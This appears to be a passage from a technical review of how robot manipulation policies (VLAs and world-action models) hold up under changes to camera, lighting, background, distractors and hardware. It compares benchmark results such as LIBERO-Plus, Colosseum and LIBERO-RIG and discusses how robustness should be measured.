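Papers on new policies now routinely report scores for all seven factors. By the usual rule, which *LeanWAM* (2026) follows, a policy may learn its tasks only from ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. This restriction matters because training on similar alterations raises scores sharply, as Fei and colleagues showed.

*ΔWAM* (October 2026) collects results for many of these policies. Five of the table's columns come from that comparison and one comes from *PLaW-VLA* (2026). Cosmos Policy and ΔWAM are *world-action models*, policies that learn to predict future video as well as actions. The others are VLAs, and PLaW-VLA also learns to predict how the scene will develop.

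| Success rate (%) | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM | X-VLA | PLaW-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.4 | 75.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 23.4 | 41.5 |
| Robot starting pose | 77.5 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 96.2 | 89.7 | 73.5 |
| Language | 85.6 | 81.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Light | 96.9 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 93.1 |
| Background | 94.6 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Sensor noise | 89.7 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 |
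| Object layout | 85.7 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 71.8 | 89.9 |

π0.5 succeeds on 85.7% of all variants, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the original ten. *ObjDream* (2026) reports 84.4% for its own policy. ΔWAM's reported total is higher still, 87.8%, but it does not fit the policy's scores on the separate factors. Weighting those by the official number of variants gives about 83%, and the same calculation for π0.5 reproduces its 85.7%.

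Changes in light and background now barely affect the strongest policies. π0.5 scores 96.9% under altered light, the same as on standard LIBERO, and ObjDream scores 98.4% for light and 98.5% for background. The camera and the starting pose remain weak points for both. Changing them lowers π0.5's score by 22 and 19 points respectively, while the next-worst factors, language and layout, lower it by 11 points each.

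The 2025 ranking still describes the leading VLAs, though the numbers are smaller. It holds less well across the field. Camera changes give one of the two lowest scores for every model in the table above, but changes to the starting pose do so only for π0.5, Cosmos Policy and ABot-M0. X-VLA and ΔWAM both get their second-highest score on starting pose. ΔWAM scores lowest on object layout, which barely stood out in 2025.

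*Leap-VLA* (2026) reports the reverse of the usual order. Its policy succeeds in 77.2% of the camera variants and 68.4% of the starting-pose variants, but only 53.5% of the lighting variants and 55.6% of the background variants. The paper attributes this to the policy relying on geometry and motion but overfitting to the colours and brightness of its training images. This explanation is plausible, but scores by factor cannot confirm it.

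The order can differ between two versions of one policy. The ABot-M0 in the table did worst on camera changes. Ma and colleagues trained their own ABot-M0 around Qwen3.5-4B, a general image-and-text model, and got almost the same total, 80.0%. Their version did worst on changes to the starting pose, with 942 successes in 1,550 attempts (60.8%), compared with 1,050 in 1,599 (65.7%) on camera changes. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

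The π0 scores changed more. *ΔWAM* lists both the scores Fei and colleagues measured, 13.8% for the camera and 6.0% for the starting pose, and those from a rerun of π0, 61.0% and 40.8%. On standard LIBERO, the rerun did slightly worse than the original, 91.3% against 94.2%. A factor score appears to depend on the particular trained copy of a model and the software around it, so it is risky to treat it as a property of the model's design.

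The benchmark RoboTwin 2.0-Plus varies the same seven factors for a two-armed robot. Of the six policies that *ΔWAM* compares there, five did worst when the camera changed, with success rates between 19% and 30%. The sixth, π0.5, did worst when the starting pose changed and second-worst when the camera changed. Its success rate also fell from 78.4% to 49.6% under altered light, which had not lowered it on LIBERO-Plus.

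### Why the order of factors depends on how one measures it

Factors have no common unit of size, which is why Wang and colleagues warned against equating their light and camera levels. The camera changes in LIBERO-Plus include doubling the camera's normal distance and swinging it around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°. Fei and colleagues describe their perturbations as "modest", which seems inconsistent with a camera twice as far away. LIBERO-MOR also reports sensitivity to the camera, but its strongest camera shift is a turn of up to 15° and a move of up to 5 centimetres.

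How much a factor harms a policy can depend heavily on the strength of the change. In *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 kept 67.0% of its normal success rate under the mildest motion blur, 35.6% under the middle setting and 0.5% under the strongest. Blur could therefore rank near the top or the bottom of a list of factors, depending on which setting the experimenter chose.

Fei and colleagues sorted the LIBERO-Plus variants into five difficulty levels by counting how many of four reference models solved each one, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. The levels therefore measure how difficult the variants were for those models, not how large the scene changes were. *Leap-VLA* succeeded on 53.3% of the variants that none of the four had solved, and failed on about a fifth of those that all four had solved.

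The patterned paper that Xie and colleagues used comes closest to a fair comparison. Otherwise, a ranking of factors makes sense only for a stated range of changes, such as the lamps and camera displacements that robots in a particular building are likely to encounter.

The second difficulty concerns the subtraction. Instead of the points lost, one can report the share of success that survives:

$$R_F = \frac{P_F}{P_T}$$

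For a single policy with a single baseline, $G_F$ and $R_F$ always put the factors in the same order, because every $P_F$ is divided by the same $P_T$. They can disagree when averaged over policies with different baselines. Across the ten models and 14,000 original variants of Fei and colleagues, the average loss was slightly larger for altered layouts (29.7 points) than for altered light (29.6 points). As a share of each model's baseline, however, the average loss was larger for light (34.6%) than for layouts (33.4%). The largest losses under altered light were for OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which had relatively low baselines, and the same loss in points is a larger share of a low baseline.

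These differences are tiny, and I would not draw conclusions from the order of light and layout. The disagreement between the gap and the ratio matters more when people compare policies. In *LIBERO-MOR*, AVA-VLA fell from 95.0% to 49.7% over all perturbations, and UniVLA fell from 79.0% to 39.7%. AVA-VLA is less robust by the gap, since it lost 45 points against UniVLA's 39, but more robust by the ratio, since it kept 52.3% of its success rate against UniVLA's 50.2%. For choosing a policy to use under such conditions, the success rate under perturbation, $P_F$, is a better guide than either measure, and AVA-VLA is 10 points ahead on it.

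Finally, the drop in a policy's success rate is limited by where it starts. OpenVLA succeeds 76.5% of the time on standard LIBERO, so no factor can lower its success rate by more than 76.5 points. Before the filtering, its success rate fell by 75 points when the camera changed and by 72 points when either the starting pose or the light changed, leaving it between 1% and 4% in each case. Because all three factors reduced success to almost zero, they cannot be ranked by the size of the drop. UniVLA's success rate fell by 91 points when the camera changed, which looks worse than OpenVLA's 75, but UniVLA still succeeded slightly more often (4.3% against 1.1%).

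The drop in score is most misleading on hard tasks, because a low starting score can't fall far. *ΔWAM* includes a test of π0.5 on a real two-armed robot, with three attempts per condition and a score for partial progress. Under green light, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.10 in a task of moving ingredients and from 0.08 to 0.00 in a cooking task. The drop is 63 points for the ingredients and 8 points for the cooking, which makes π0.5 look more robust at cooking even though its cooking score fell to zero.

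A gap can also narrow because the baseline drops. In Factor World, some policies did slightly worse in their training conditions as the number of training environments grew, which by itself reduces $P_T - P_F$. Their success under new conditions also rose, so the improvement was real, but the gap alone could not show this. *LIBERO-MOR* recommends reporting the success rates before and after the change, with the ratio as a supplement. For the cooking task, this would show success falling from 0.08 to 0.00, making it clear that the gap is small because the policy rarely succeeded even before the change.

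## Colour, texture, lighting, background and distractor objects

A new tablecloth, a coloured lamp or a few extra objects on the table change the camera images but usually don't change how the arm should move. A policy that finds the object named in the instruction and grasps it should succeed as often as before. Studies disagree about how much success rates actually drop. Changed lighting is among the most harmful factors in one benchmark and has almost no effect in another.

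### The Colosseum

The 2024 benchmark *THE COLOSSEUM* includes most of these changes in one simulator. It has 20 single-arm tasks, from closing a box to emptying a dishwasher, and 14 factors that can be varied. Nine mainly alter appearance: the colour and texture of the target object, the object that receives it, and the table; the colour of the light; the texture of the walls; and added distractors. The other five are the camera position, the sizes of the two objects, and the friction and mass of the object the robot moves.

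The researchers recorded 100 scripted demonstrations per task in unchanged scenes and trained four models on them. They then ran 25 episodes for each task with each factor that applied to it. A fifth model, VoxPoser, needs no demonstrations. It uses a language model to write code that marks on a 3D map of the scene where the gripper should and should not go.

Two of the trained models, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, take ordinary colour images. Each uses a fixed encoder that other researchers had pretrained on real-world images, so training adjusts only a small network that outputs the gripper's next pose. The other two, PerAct and RVT, also use depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the image. PerAct sorts the scene's coloured points into a grid of a million cells, each about a centimetre wide. RVT rebuilds the scene as a cloud of coloured points and renders it from new viewpoints. Both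 learned their visual processing only from the robot demonstrations.

Averaging the published per-task results over all 20 tasks gives these success rates for the two 3D models.

| What changed | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Colour of the target object | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Colour of the light | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Colour of the table | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Texture of the table | 23.2% | 45.2% |
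| Texture of the walls | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Camera position | 36.3% | 42.2% |

Each figure comes from about 500 episodes, so chance can move it by roughly 4 points either way. Each model also had only one training run, and a second might shift the numbers further.

RVT lost 18 points when the target object changed colour, and PerAct lost 10. Moving the cameras made no measurable difference, as expected from the design, because the coloured points still land in nearly the same grid cells after a small camera move. But the points keep their colours, so a repainted object puts colour values in the grid that never occurred in training.

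The two models differ on other factors. Distractors reduced RVT's successes by more than half, while a new table texture did not reduce them. PerAct's success rate fell most with a new table texture and only 7 points with distractors. The paper's overall list of the worst factors (distractors, target colour and lighting) therefore does not exactly match the results for either model.

The paper reports that the 2D models lost the most performance when the colours of objects and lights, the textures or the camera position changed. The evidence for this is weak because the models rarely succeeded even with nothing changed. R3M-MLP succeeded in 2.9% of episodes and MVP-MLP in 3.4%, and each failed every episode on 15 of the 20 tasks, so the percentage drops depend on a handful of episodes. The paper also reports that distractors did not hurt MVP-MLP and suggests that pretraining on cluttered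 photographs may be the reason. MVP-MLP's average success rate rose from 3.4% to 3.8% with distractors, but only because it closed a laptop lid more often (40% of episodes instead of 8%). On the other tasks taken together, it did worse.

VoxPoser has the same problem in a milder form. It succeeded at only two tasks, but on one of them, sliding a block to a target, its success rate stayed between 60% and 88% when any one aspect of appearance changed, compared with 76% normally. It had not learned the block's appearance from demonstrations, so a new colour was not a departure from its training.

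The researchers also built four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real arm. They trained PerAct on five demonstrations per task and tested each condition in three runs of ten episodes. Printing the target object in a different colour cut success by 82.6%, while printing it in a different size raised success by 4.34%. Both figures appear to be relative to the original success rate, since they match a loss of 19 and a gain of 1 from a baseline of 23 successes. With the recoloured object, the robot often misjudged the grasp pose. The researchers blame the 3D encoder, which had no pretraining, but the demonstrations matter too, because five recordings of an object in one colour don't show a policy that colour is irrelevant.

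Simulated and real success rates agreed reasonably well overall ($R^2 = 0.614$, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). The match was closer for distractors and for light and table colour (0.74 to 0.94) than for the colour of the target object (about 0.5), so the simulator is less reliable for the factor that reduced success most on the real robot.

### Colosseum V2

Morgan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as Colosseum V2 on a simulator that runs thousands of scenes in parallel, which let them use 200 episodes for each pairing of task and perturbation instead of 25. It has 16 tasks for one arm, 12 for two arms, and 19 perturbations. Eleven of the perturbations are visual: the nine above, a new background colour and a moved camera. The others change the instruction, the objects' sizes or their poses, or combine everything.

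They compared ACT, trained from scratch, with the pretrained π0.5. Both learned from 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task.

| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with nothing changed | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Average drop under visual changes | 28.6% | 29.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

Morgan and colleagues conclude that π0.5 generalizes better to visual changes and that ACT is the better specialist. The first conclusion is probably right, though the table overstates the difference. With two arms, π0.5's baseline is only 12.6%, so it cannot drop far. The one-arm results are much stronger evidence, because the baselines differ by only 8 points while the drops differ by 21.

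It is also unclear whether the drops are in percentage points or relative to the baseline success rate. The corresponding plot shows raw success rates, which suggests percentage points. The averages cover only tasks with a baseline of at least 10%, so the figures for ACT and π0.5 may describe different sets of tasks.

Morgan and colleagues suggest two reasons for π0.5's smaller drop. Its image encoder has about 400 million parameters, against 11 million for ACT's, and its developers trained it for 280,000 steps on images and text from the web. The experiment can't separate the effects of encoder size and pretraining. The models also used different learning rates and batch sizes (256 for ACT and 4 for π0.5), which may explain part of the difference in baselines.

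To check the simulator, the researchers reproduced five one-arm tasks on a real robot and trained a new ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task. They tested it in seven conditions, including the unchanged scene, with 20 trials for each of the 35 pairs. Simulated and real success rates were related, but loosely ($R^2 = 0.49$). The best-fitting line was

$$\text{success}_{\text{sim}} = 0.86 \times \text{success}_{\text{real}} + 15.1$$

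so a condition in which the real robot succeeded 30% of the time would score about 41% in simulation. Some of the scatter must be chance, with only 20 real trials per pair.

A correlation over task-perturbation pairs also mixes task difficulty with the effect of the perturbation. An easy task will score well in simulation and on hardware whatever the lighting, which raises $R^2$ without showing that the simulator ranks the perturbations correctly. Morgan and colleagues' second comparison is more useful because it divides each result by the success rate on the same task in the unchanged scene. The simulated and real values then differed by 12.3 points on average, which is accurate enough to identify a perturbation that halves success but not to rank several that each reduce it by 10%. The check used only ACT, so nobody has yet confirmed on hardware the benchmark's finding that π0.5 is more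 robust.

### Which pretrained encoders cope with visual change

ACT and π0.5 differ in many ways, so a comparison that changes only the encoder is more informative. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) froze 15 pretrained encoders and trained the same kind of small network on top of each by imitation. They used ten simulated tasks, three training runs and two camera angles, and tested the policies under new lighting, new textures, and one, three or nine distractors.

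Four of the encoders were designed for robots and pretrained largely on videos of people handling objects. They include R3M and MVP, the two that the 2D models in *THE COLOSSEUM* use. In the training scenes, R3M and another of the four, VIP, comfortably beat standard encoders. Under visual changes, however, the best of the four ranked seventh out of 15, and one version of MVP fell from 39.9% success to 6.6%. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of 1.2 million photographs, did better than the robot encoders, although some of them were pretrained on a collection of 4.5 million video frames.

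Burns and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict which encoders hold up. Their best candidate applies to *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and calculate how much weight, or attention, each patch should get. One can draw the heavily weighted patches as a region $A$ and compare it with the true outline $B$ of the objects, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

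The index is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Some of these encoders outline objects without being trained to do so. Vision transformers with a higher index kept a higher success rate under visual changes, including when the number of distractors grew. Accuracy at naming the contents of photographs was a poor predictor of success under these changes. So was *shape bias*, the tendency to recognise things by shape instead of texture, although shape bias looked promising for ResNets, an older type of image network.

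This would explain the advantage of pretraining. If the encoder already separates objects from their surroundings, the small network on top can base its motions on features of the object, which a new tablecloth disturbs less. But the result is a correlation across a small set of encoders, and the real-robot test supporting it is weak. In that test, a policy had to pick up a screwdriver after both the screwdriver's position and the direction of the light had changed. MoCo-v3, which has a high Jaccard index, succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and MVP in none. If the encoders were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

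A later paper, *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026), tested the segmentation measure as a predictor of policy success in several simulators. The measure did well on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks where the policy has to locate objects accurately, but much worse in all the others, so it is not a general test of encoder quality. This is compatible with the result from Burns and colleagues, because they were predicting success after a visual change, while the later paper was predicting a policy's success rate. The later paper also finds no single best encoder.

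Chen and colleagues add that pretraining can even hurt. When they replaced the vision transformer in their small policy with a ResNet of similar size, pretraining on ImageNet lowered success on standard LIBERO from 82.1% to 74.5%. The largest drop was on LIBERO-Goal, from 72.8% to 37.0%. The pretrained ResNet's features identified the task perfectly but apparently lacked the fine detail needed to carry it out, possibly because an encoder trained to classify images can discard the exact positions of objects.

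A good encoder does not solve the problem of clutter either. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) used the same family of pretrained transformers that worked best for Chen and colleagues. Across seven simulated settings, a standard Diffusion Policy with this encoder succeeded in 41.0% of cluttered scenes. Giving the encoder information about which objects matter, while leaving the rest of the image visible, raised this to 59.7%.

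### Clutter and look-alikes

Distractor objects can test different abilities. A tin in the corner of the table only makes the image unfamiliar, but a red ball beside a red apple also requires the policy to tell two similar objects apart.

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these cases using INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. Besides success, they recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, which they call *intention*. They tested four VLAs in each task's 24 scene configurations, with three random seeds. The table gives intention first and success second. In the last two columns, the instruction describes the object indirectly, for example as a rabbit's favourite vegetable.

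| Intention / success (%) | Original tasks | With distractors | Indirect description | Indirect description and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on robot data | 99 / 48 | 83 / 25 | 90 / 26 | 39 / 11 |
| π0, without that pretraining | 100 / 68 | 85 / 25 | 94 / 41 | 55 / 15 |
| Magma | 97 / 29 | 84 / 18 | 87 / 18 | 56 / 13 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 / 40 | 62 / 19 | 91 / 23 | 51 / 8 |

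The columns contain different tasks, so the differences between them only approximate the generalization gaps. Distractors alone cut success by more than a third for every model, but the gripper usually still went near the right object for three of the four. Many of these failures therefore happened after the policy had apparently picked the right target.

Fang and colleagues also counted how often the robot moved an object it had no reason to touch. This rate stayed near zero with ordinary clutter around the carrot. It rose steeply, most of all for the pretrained π0, when they both added a toy rabbit and asked for the rabbit's favourite vegetable. All the models often disturbed the wrong object when an orange was beside a carton of orange juice, even though the instruction named the juice. The word "orange" fits both objects, so this distractor interferes with the instruction as well as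 the image.

In such cases the intention measure can record a correct intention by mistake, because a gripper heading for the orange may pass within the required distance of the carton next to it.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced the red apple the robot was supposed to pack with a red block. In simple scenes, π0.5 correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials, but in cluttered scenes the policies tended to grasp any conspicuous object within reach.

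*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It tested three VLAs and three world-action models on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, with ten attempts per case. Distractors that shared the target's category, colour, shape or use lowered π0.5's success rate by 3 to 9 points from a baseline of 97.2%. Most of the other models' losses were similarly small.

LIBERO's nearly fixed target position probably explains this, because it lets a policy succeed without telling the two objects apart. Two other results fit this explanation. Covering the target object in the images left average success between 81% and 93%, depending on the model. Moving the target nearby and putting a distractor in its usual place reduced π0.5's success to 22.3%, while four of the other models scored between 4% and 15%, though this test also changes the correct motion. The small losses from look-alikes on LIBERO are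 therefore weak evidence that these policies can recognise the target.

### Clutter in the robot's path

Distractors can also physically obstruct the robot. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed them in the space that the arms sweep through during a normal demonstration. Their benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in simulated offices and kitchens, and each policy trained on 100 uncluttered and 100 cluttered demonstrations per task.

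Clutter lowered success from 70% to 61% for π0.5, from 60% to 47% for π0 and from 50% to 40% for X-VLA. It also raised π0.5's collision rate from 12% to 32%. Li and colleagues count a collision when the robot noticeably displaces or tilts another object or presses hard against furniture. A policy that ignored the obstacles and repeated its usual motion would hit them, so this kind of clutter changes the correct motion as well as the images. Most of the effect came with the first six objects, and adding more, up to 15, made little further difference.

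The training data mattered more than the choice of policy. On a subset of 12 tasks, π0.5 trained only on uncluttered demonstrations succeeded in 71.2% of uncluttered scenes and 23.8% of cluttered ones. When trained on the same number of cluttered demonstrations, it succeeded in 66.7% of uncluttered scenes and 55.4% of cluttered ones. Demonstrations with obstacles taught the robot to avoid them and only slightly reduced its success in uncluttered scenes.

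On real robots, the effect of ordinary clutter varies widely. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 90% of 20 attempts at two tasks, moving a cucumber and handing over a flower. Placing other objects on the table cut this to 35%. *ManiUnit* (2026) reports that, for picking up an object, distractors and colour changes lowered success by at most 11.4 points for any of four policies, and that a new target position reduced it by more for all four.

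### Dim, blurred, late and contradictory images

*RoboLight* (2026) separately varied the colour, brightness and direction of the light for a real robot in an enclosure with controlled lamps. Changing the colour lowered Diffusion Policy's success more consistently across three tasks than changing the brightness or direction. It hurt the robot's ability to locate some objects, such as a green cube, more than others, whereas changing the direction lowered success about equally for all objects. The uneven effect of colour is what one would expect if the policy finds objects partly by colour, because a coloured lamp alters some colours more than others.

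Brightness changes can have little effect on success. *RoboLab* (2026) reports success of 90% to 100% for generalist policies on two simple simulated tasks under new shadows, new colour temperatures and brightness changes of up to 500 times. New backgrounds and table textures reduced their success by less than 5%. A real-robot study, *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), gives one reason to treat such numbers with caution. The researchers cut the room light to about an eleventh of its original level and ran 80 attempts with four policies, including ACT and π0.5. The recorded images were barely darker because the cameras had compensated, so, as the researchers point out, the study is more informative about the cameras than about the policies.

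Li and colleagues found no loss from visual changes of this kind. When they varied the lighting, blurred the images or shifted them by up to 5 pixels, average success rose by 3 or 4 points for all three policies. They suggest that the shifting image might make a policy re-aim more often. Chance is a simpler explanation, because differences of up to 4 or 5 points are unremarkable with about 480 attempts per policy in the unchanged condition. The blur was also very slight, only half a pixel wide, whereas π0.5 almost always failed under the strongest setting in LIBERO-MOR.

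All of these changes leave the images current and consistent with one another, but *LIBERO-VPro* also delays or freezes one camera's images while the other camera works normally. Because the arm has moved since the old image was taken, the policy may correct an error that no longer exists. Averaged over these conditions, success fell from above 90% to between 17% and 35%. Five of the six models depended more on the wrist camera than on the third-person camera. Brief blackouts or bursts of noise did much less damage, leaving success between 68% and 86%, and were least harmful during the grasp.

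In other runs the two cameras' images conflicted, for example by showing the target in different places. Conflicts about the target's position or existence were more harmful than conflicts about the number of objects. One world-action model, LingBot-VA, can also predict future images. When it received those predictions instead of real images after the first frame, its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%.

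The researchers repeated four of the tests on a real arm with ten attempts per condition. The table gives the number of successes.

| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, pick and place | LaWAM, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Third-person image black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target hidden from the third-person camera only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distractor in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
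| Third-person image one planning step late | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Delayed images severely impaired π0.5 on the longer pick-and-place task but not on the simpler one. Losing an image or receiving a contradictory one almost always caused failure, even when the other camera could still see the target. Unlike a new tablecloth, these faults leave part of the visual input missing or false. They matter for the same deployments because cables fail and camera streams lag in ordinary use.

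### Why the results for lighting and background differ

The results disagree partly because the changes differ in size, and the stated size can be misleading. An elevenfold drop in room light barely changed the images on one robot. *Ego Guidance* tested π0.5 with the white light dimmed and an added coloured lamp that cycled 1.5 times a second, and the policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at moving the cucumber. Only the second change is sure to have altered what the policy received. Measuring the images as well as the lamp would make such results easier to compare.

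The variety of the training data also matters, as Xie and colleagues suspected for backgrounds. *RoboAug* (2026) tested this directly by training ACT on ten LIBERO tasks with 50 demonstrations each. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, ACT succeeded in 78.9% of attempts under new lighting and 74.5% with new backgrounds. Adding edited versions of the same images to the training set raised these rates to 89.6% and 91.3%. The tasks and recorded motions stayed the same, so benchmark results for new backgrounds depend partly on the images in the training set.

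A scene change can affect a policy only if it alters the policy's input. PerAct and RVT receive the position of every point along with its colour, so they tolerate a small camera move but not a repainted object. When a policy relies mainly on a wrist camera, the gripper and the object fill most of the image. New wallpaper hardly appears in it, but a new table surface surrounds the object in almost every frame. This may be why changing the wall reduced performance only slightly in *THE COLOSSEUM* and in Xie and colleagues' real-robot tests, while changing the table reduced it much more in several of the same comparisons.

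Pretraining probably helps, but it doesn't by itself determine how robust a policy is to these changes. Changing the lighting didn't hurt π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus but hurt it badly on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. On a checkered tablecloth in *Ego Guidance*, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials at moving the cucumber and 2 of 10 at handing over the flower. The pretrained model was the same each time, but the demonstrations, the task and the particular lamp or cloth differed.

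## Camera position and robot setup

Camera changes remain a weak point even for π0.5, which lighting changes on LIBERO-Plus barely affect. This is partly because moving the camera shifts where a bottle appears in the image, while changing the tablecloth does not.

### From a moved camera to a wrong motion

Suppose a camera stands 1 metre from the salad dressing and never moves while people record the demonstrations. An object at distance $Z$ from the camera and $X$ to the side of its line of sight appears in pixel column

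$$u = c + f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $c$ is the central column and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. As long as the camera stays put, each column at a given distance corresponds to one place on the table. A policy can therefore learn the conversion $X = Z(u-c)/f$ and reach for that place. Because this rule reproduces the demonstrations, behaviour cloning doesn't penalise it.

Now someone knocks the mount, and the camera turns by 5° on the spot. A bottle that stood straight ahead, at $X = 0$, appears in column $c + f\tan 5°$. The old rule then gives

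$$X = Z \tan 5° = 1\ \text{m} \times 0.087 \approx 9\ \text{cm}$$

The focal length cancels out, so a different lens would not help. The gripper in LIBERO opens 7.9 cm, so the hand comes down beside the bottle. If the bottle is 5 cm wide, the open gripper has about 1.5 cm to spare on each side, and a much smaller turn of 0.8° uses that up.

Closed-loop control doesn't fix this, because every later image comes from the same turned camera, so the rule keeps giving the same wrong position. A policy would do better if it used the gap between the gripper and the bottle in the image, since turning the camera shifts both by about the same amount.

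That stops working once the camera moves. *PAIR* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that appears to the left of a mug from one camera and to the right of it from another, although the arm should move the same way in both cases. Two different arm poses can also look alike from two different cameras.

To move the robot correctly, a policy needs the transformation between the camera's coordinates and the robot's. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this transformation as a hidden variable because it never appears in the input. The network instead encodes it in its weights, which are wrong as soon as the camera moves. In the paper's simulation, π0 trained from a single viewpoint succeeded 65.3% of the time from that viewpoint and 6.3% after the camera moved 15° around the robot.

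They also tested π0 on a real arm, after training it on images from five cameras without the wrist camera. Its success rate was 63.3% with the test cameras in their usual places, and fell to 53.3%, 39.3% and 16.0% when they moved the cameras 5°, 10° and 15° around the robot's base. Moving a camera this way changes the view less than turning it on the spot. In the camera's view, the scene rotates about the base, so an object 50 cm from the base appears to move about 4 cm at 5° and 13 cm at 15°.

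### Wrist cameras and blacked-out images

Moving the outside camera doesn't affect the wrist camera's image. Fei and colleagues measured how much the wrist camera helps by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT without it. On their original 14,000 variants, the standard version succeeded in 59.7% of attempts under camera changes, and the version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. On standard LIBERO the two were nearly equal, at 97.1% and 95.3%.

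The two versions also differed in training, since the standard one has a separate model for each suite and the other is a single model trained on all four. But a model trained on all four suites with both cameras scored 57.9% under camera changes, so the wrist camera very probably made the difference.

They then replaced every image with a black frame, and success rates fell to nearly zero. When they replaced only the third-person image, three of the models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

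Fei and colleagues use this result to explain why altered lighting hurts some models so little. They think it mostly changes the third-person image, while the wrist camera's close-up view stays stable enough to guide the grasp. Other scores fit this explanation. Under altered lighting, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with the wrist camera and 27 without it, and the three models that lost most, OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, have only the third-person view. The blackout test shows that a policy can often manage with the wrist images, but it doesn't measure how much the lighting changes them.

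Policies may cope better without a third-person image in LIBERO than elsewhere, because an arm that starts with its usual motion will probably bring the wrist camera close enough to see the nearly fixed target. On the real arm in *LIBERO-VPro*, policies almost always failed when the third-person image was black.

A policy that depends on its wrist camera is also vulnerable when that camera moves. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) shifted one camera at a time on LIBERO-Long. Averaged over three sizes of shift, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts with the third-person camera moved and 28.6% with the wrist camera moved. The shifts of the two cameras are not equivalent, but a wrist camera slipping a few centimetres on its bracket is enough to cause failures.

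### Eleven changes to the hardware

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, changed 11 properties of the robot's hardware, one at a time, and kept each LIBERO task's instruction, objects, goal and success test the same. They tested nine policies at five levels of severity, with 500 attempts per condition and 881,500 in total. The table gives average success for the eight policies that ran on all four LIBERO suites. With nothing changed, these eight succeeded in 93.2% of attempts.

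| What changes | Mildest to strongest | Middle level | Success at middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person camera moves around the workspace, still aimed at it | 5° to 50°, up to 1.6 times nearer or farther | 20°, 1.2 times | 44.8% |
| Third-person camera turns on the spot | 2° to 25° | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot's base moves and rotates | 1 cm and 2° to 15 cm and 25° | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Every motion goes in a rotated direction | 2° to 25° | 10° | 75.2% |
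| Third-person camera's field of view, normally 45° | ±2° to ±18° | ±8° | 77.7% |
| Commands per second, normally 20 | 25, 10, 50, 5, 100 | 50 | 78.6% |
| Table height (two suites only) | ±1 cm to ±10 cm | ±4 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of the gripper's pads | ±5% to ±25% | ±15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera turns and slides on its mount | 1° and 2 mm to 15° and 30 mm | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% |
| Every motion comes out too large or too small | ±5% to ±50% | ±20% | 90.8% |
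| Noise in the hand position and orientation reported to the policy | 2 mm and 0.5° to 50 mm and 8° | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

Across all 11 axes, success fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as the changes grew stronger. At the strongest level, success was lowest with rotated motions (27.9%), a moved camera (30.6%), a turned camera (30.7%) and a shifted base (33.1%).

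Objects leaving the picture do not fully explain the camera results. In about 5% of attempts with altered cameras, a relevant object was never visible in the moved view. But OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell to 23% with the camera moved 35°, even though every relevant object stayed in view.

A policy that followed the pixel rule exactly would fail after a 5° turn, but most of these policies did not fail. π0.5 kept at least 90% of its normal success rate up to 10°, and OpenVLA-OFT up to 5°. NORA, which uses only the third-person camera, dropped below 90% at 2°. X-VLA also did, although it has a wrist camera. X-VLA outputs absolute target positions for the hand, which have to be right in the robot's coordinates, whereas the other policies output small relative motions that only have to bring the hand closer.

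For rotated motions, the advantage reverses. X-VLA averaged 96.8% over the five levels, almost its normal rate, while OpenVLA-OFT averaged 67.3%. Cui and colleagues suggest that an absolute target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining distance, while errors in relative motions accumulate. They caution that X-VLA also differs from OpenVLA-OFT in training data and chunk length.

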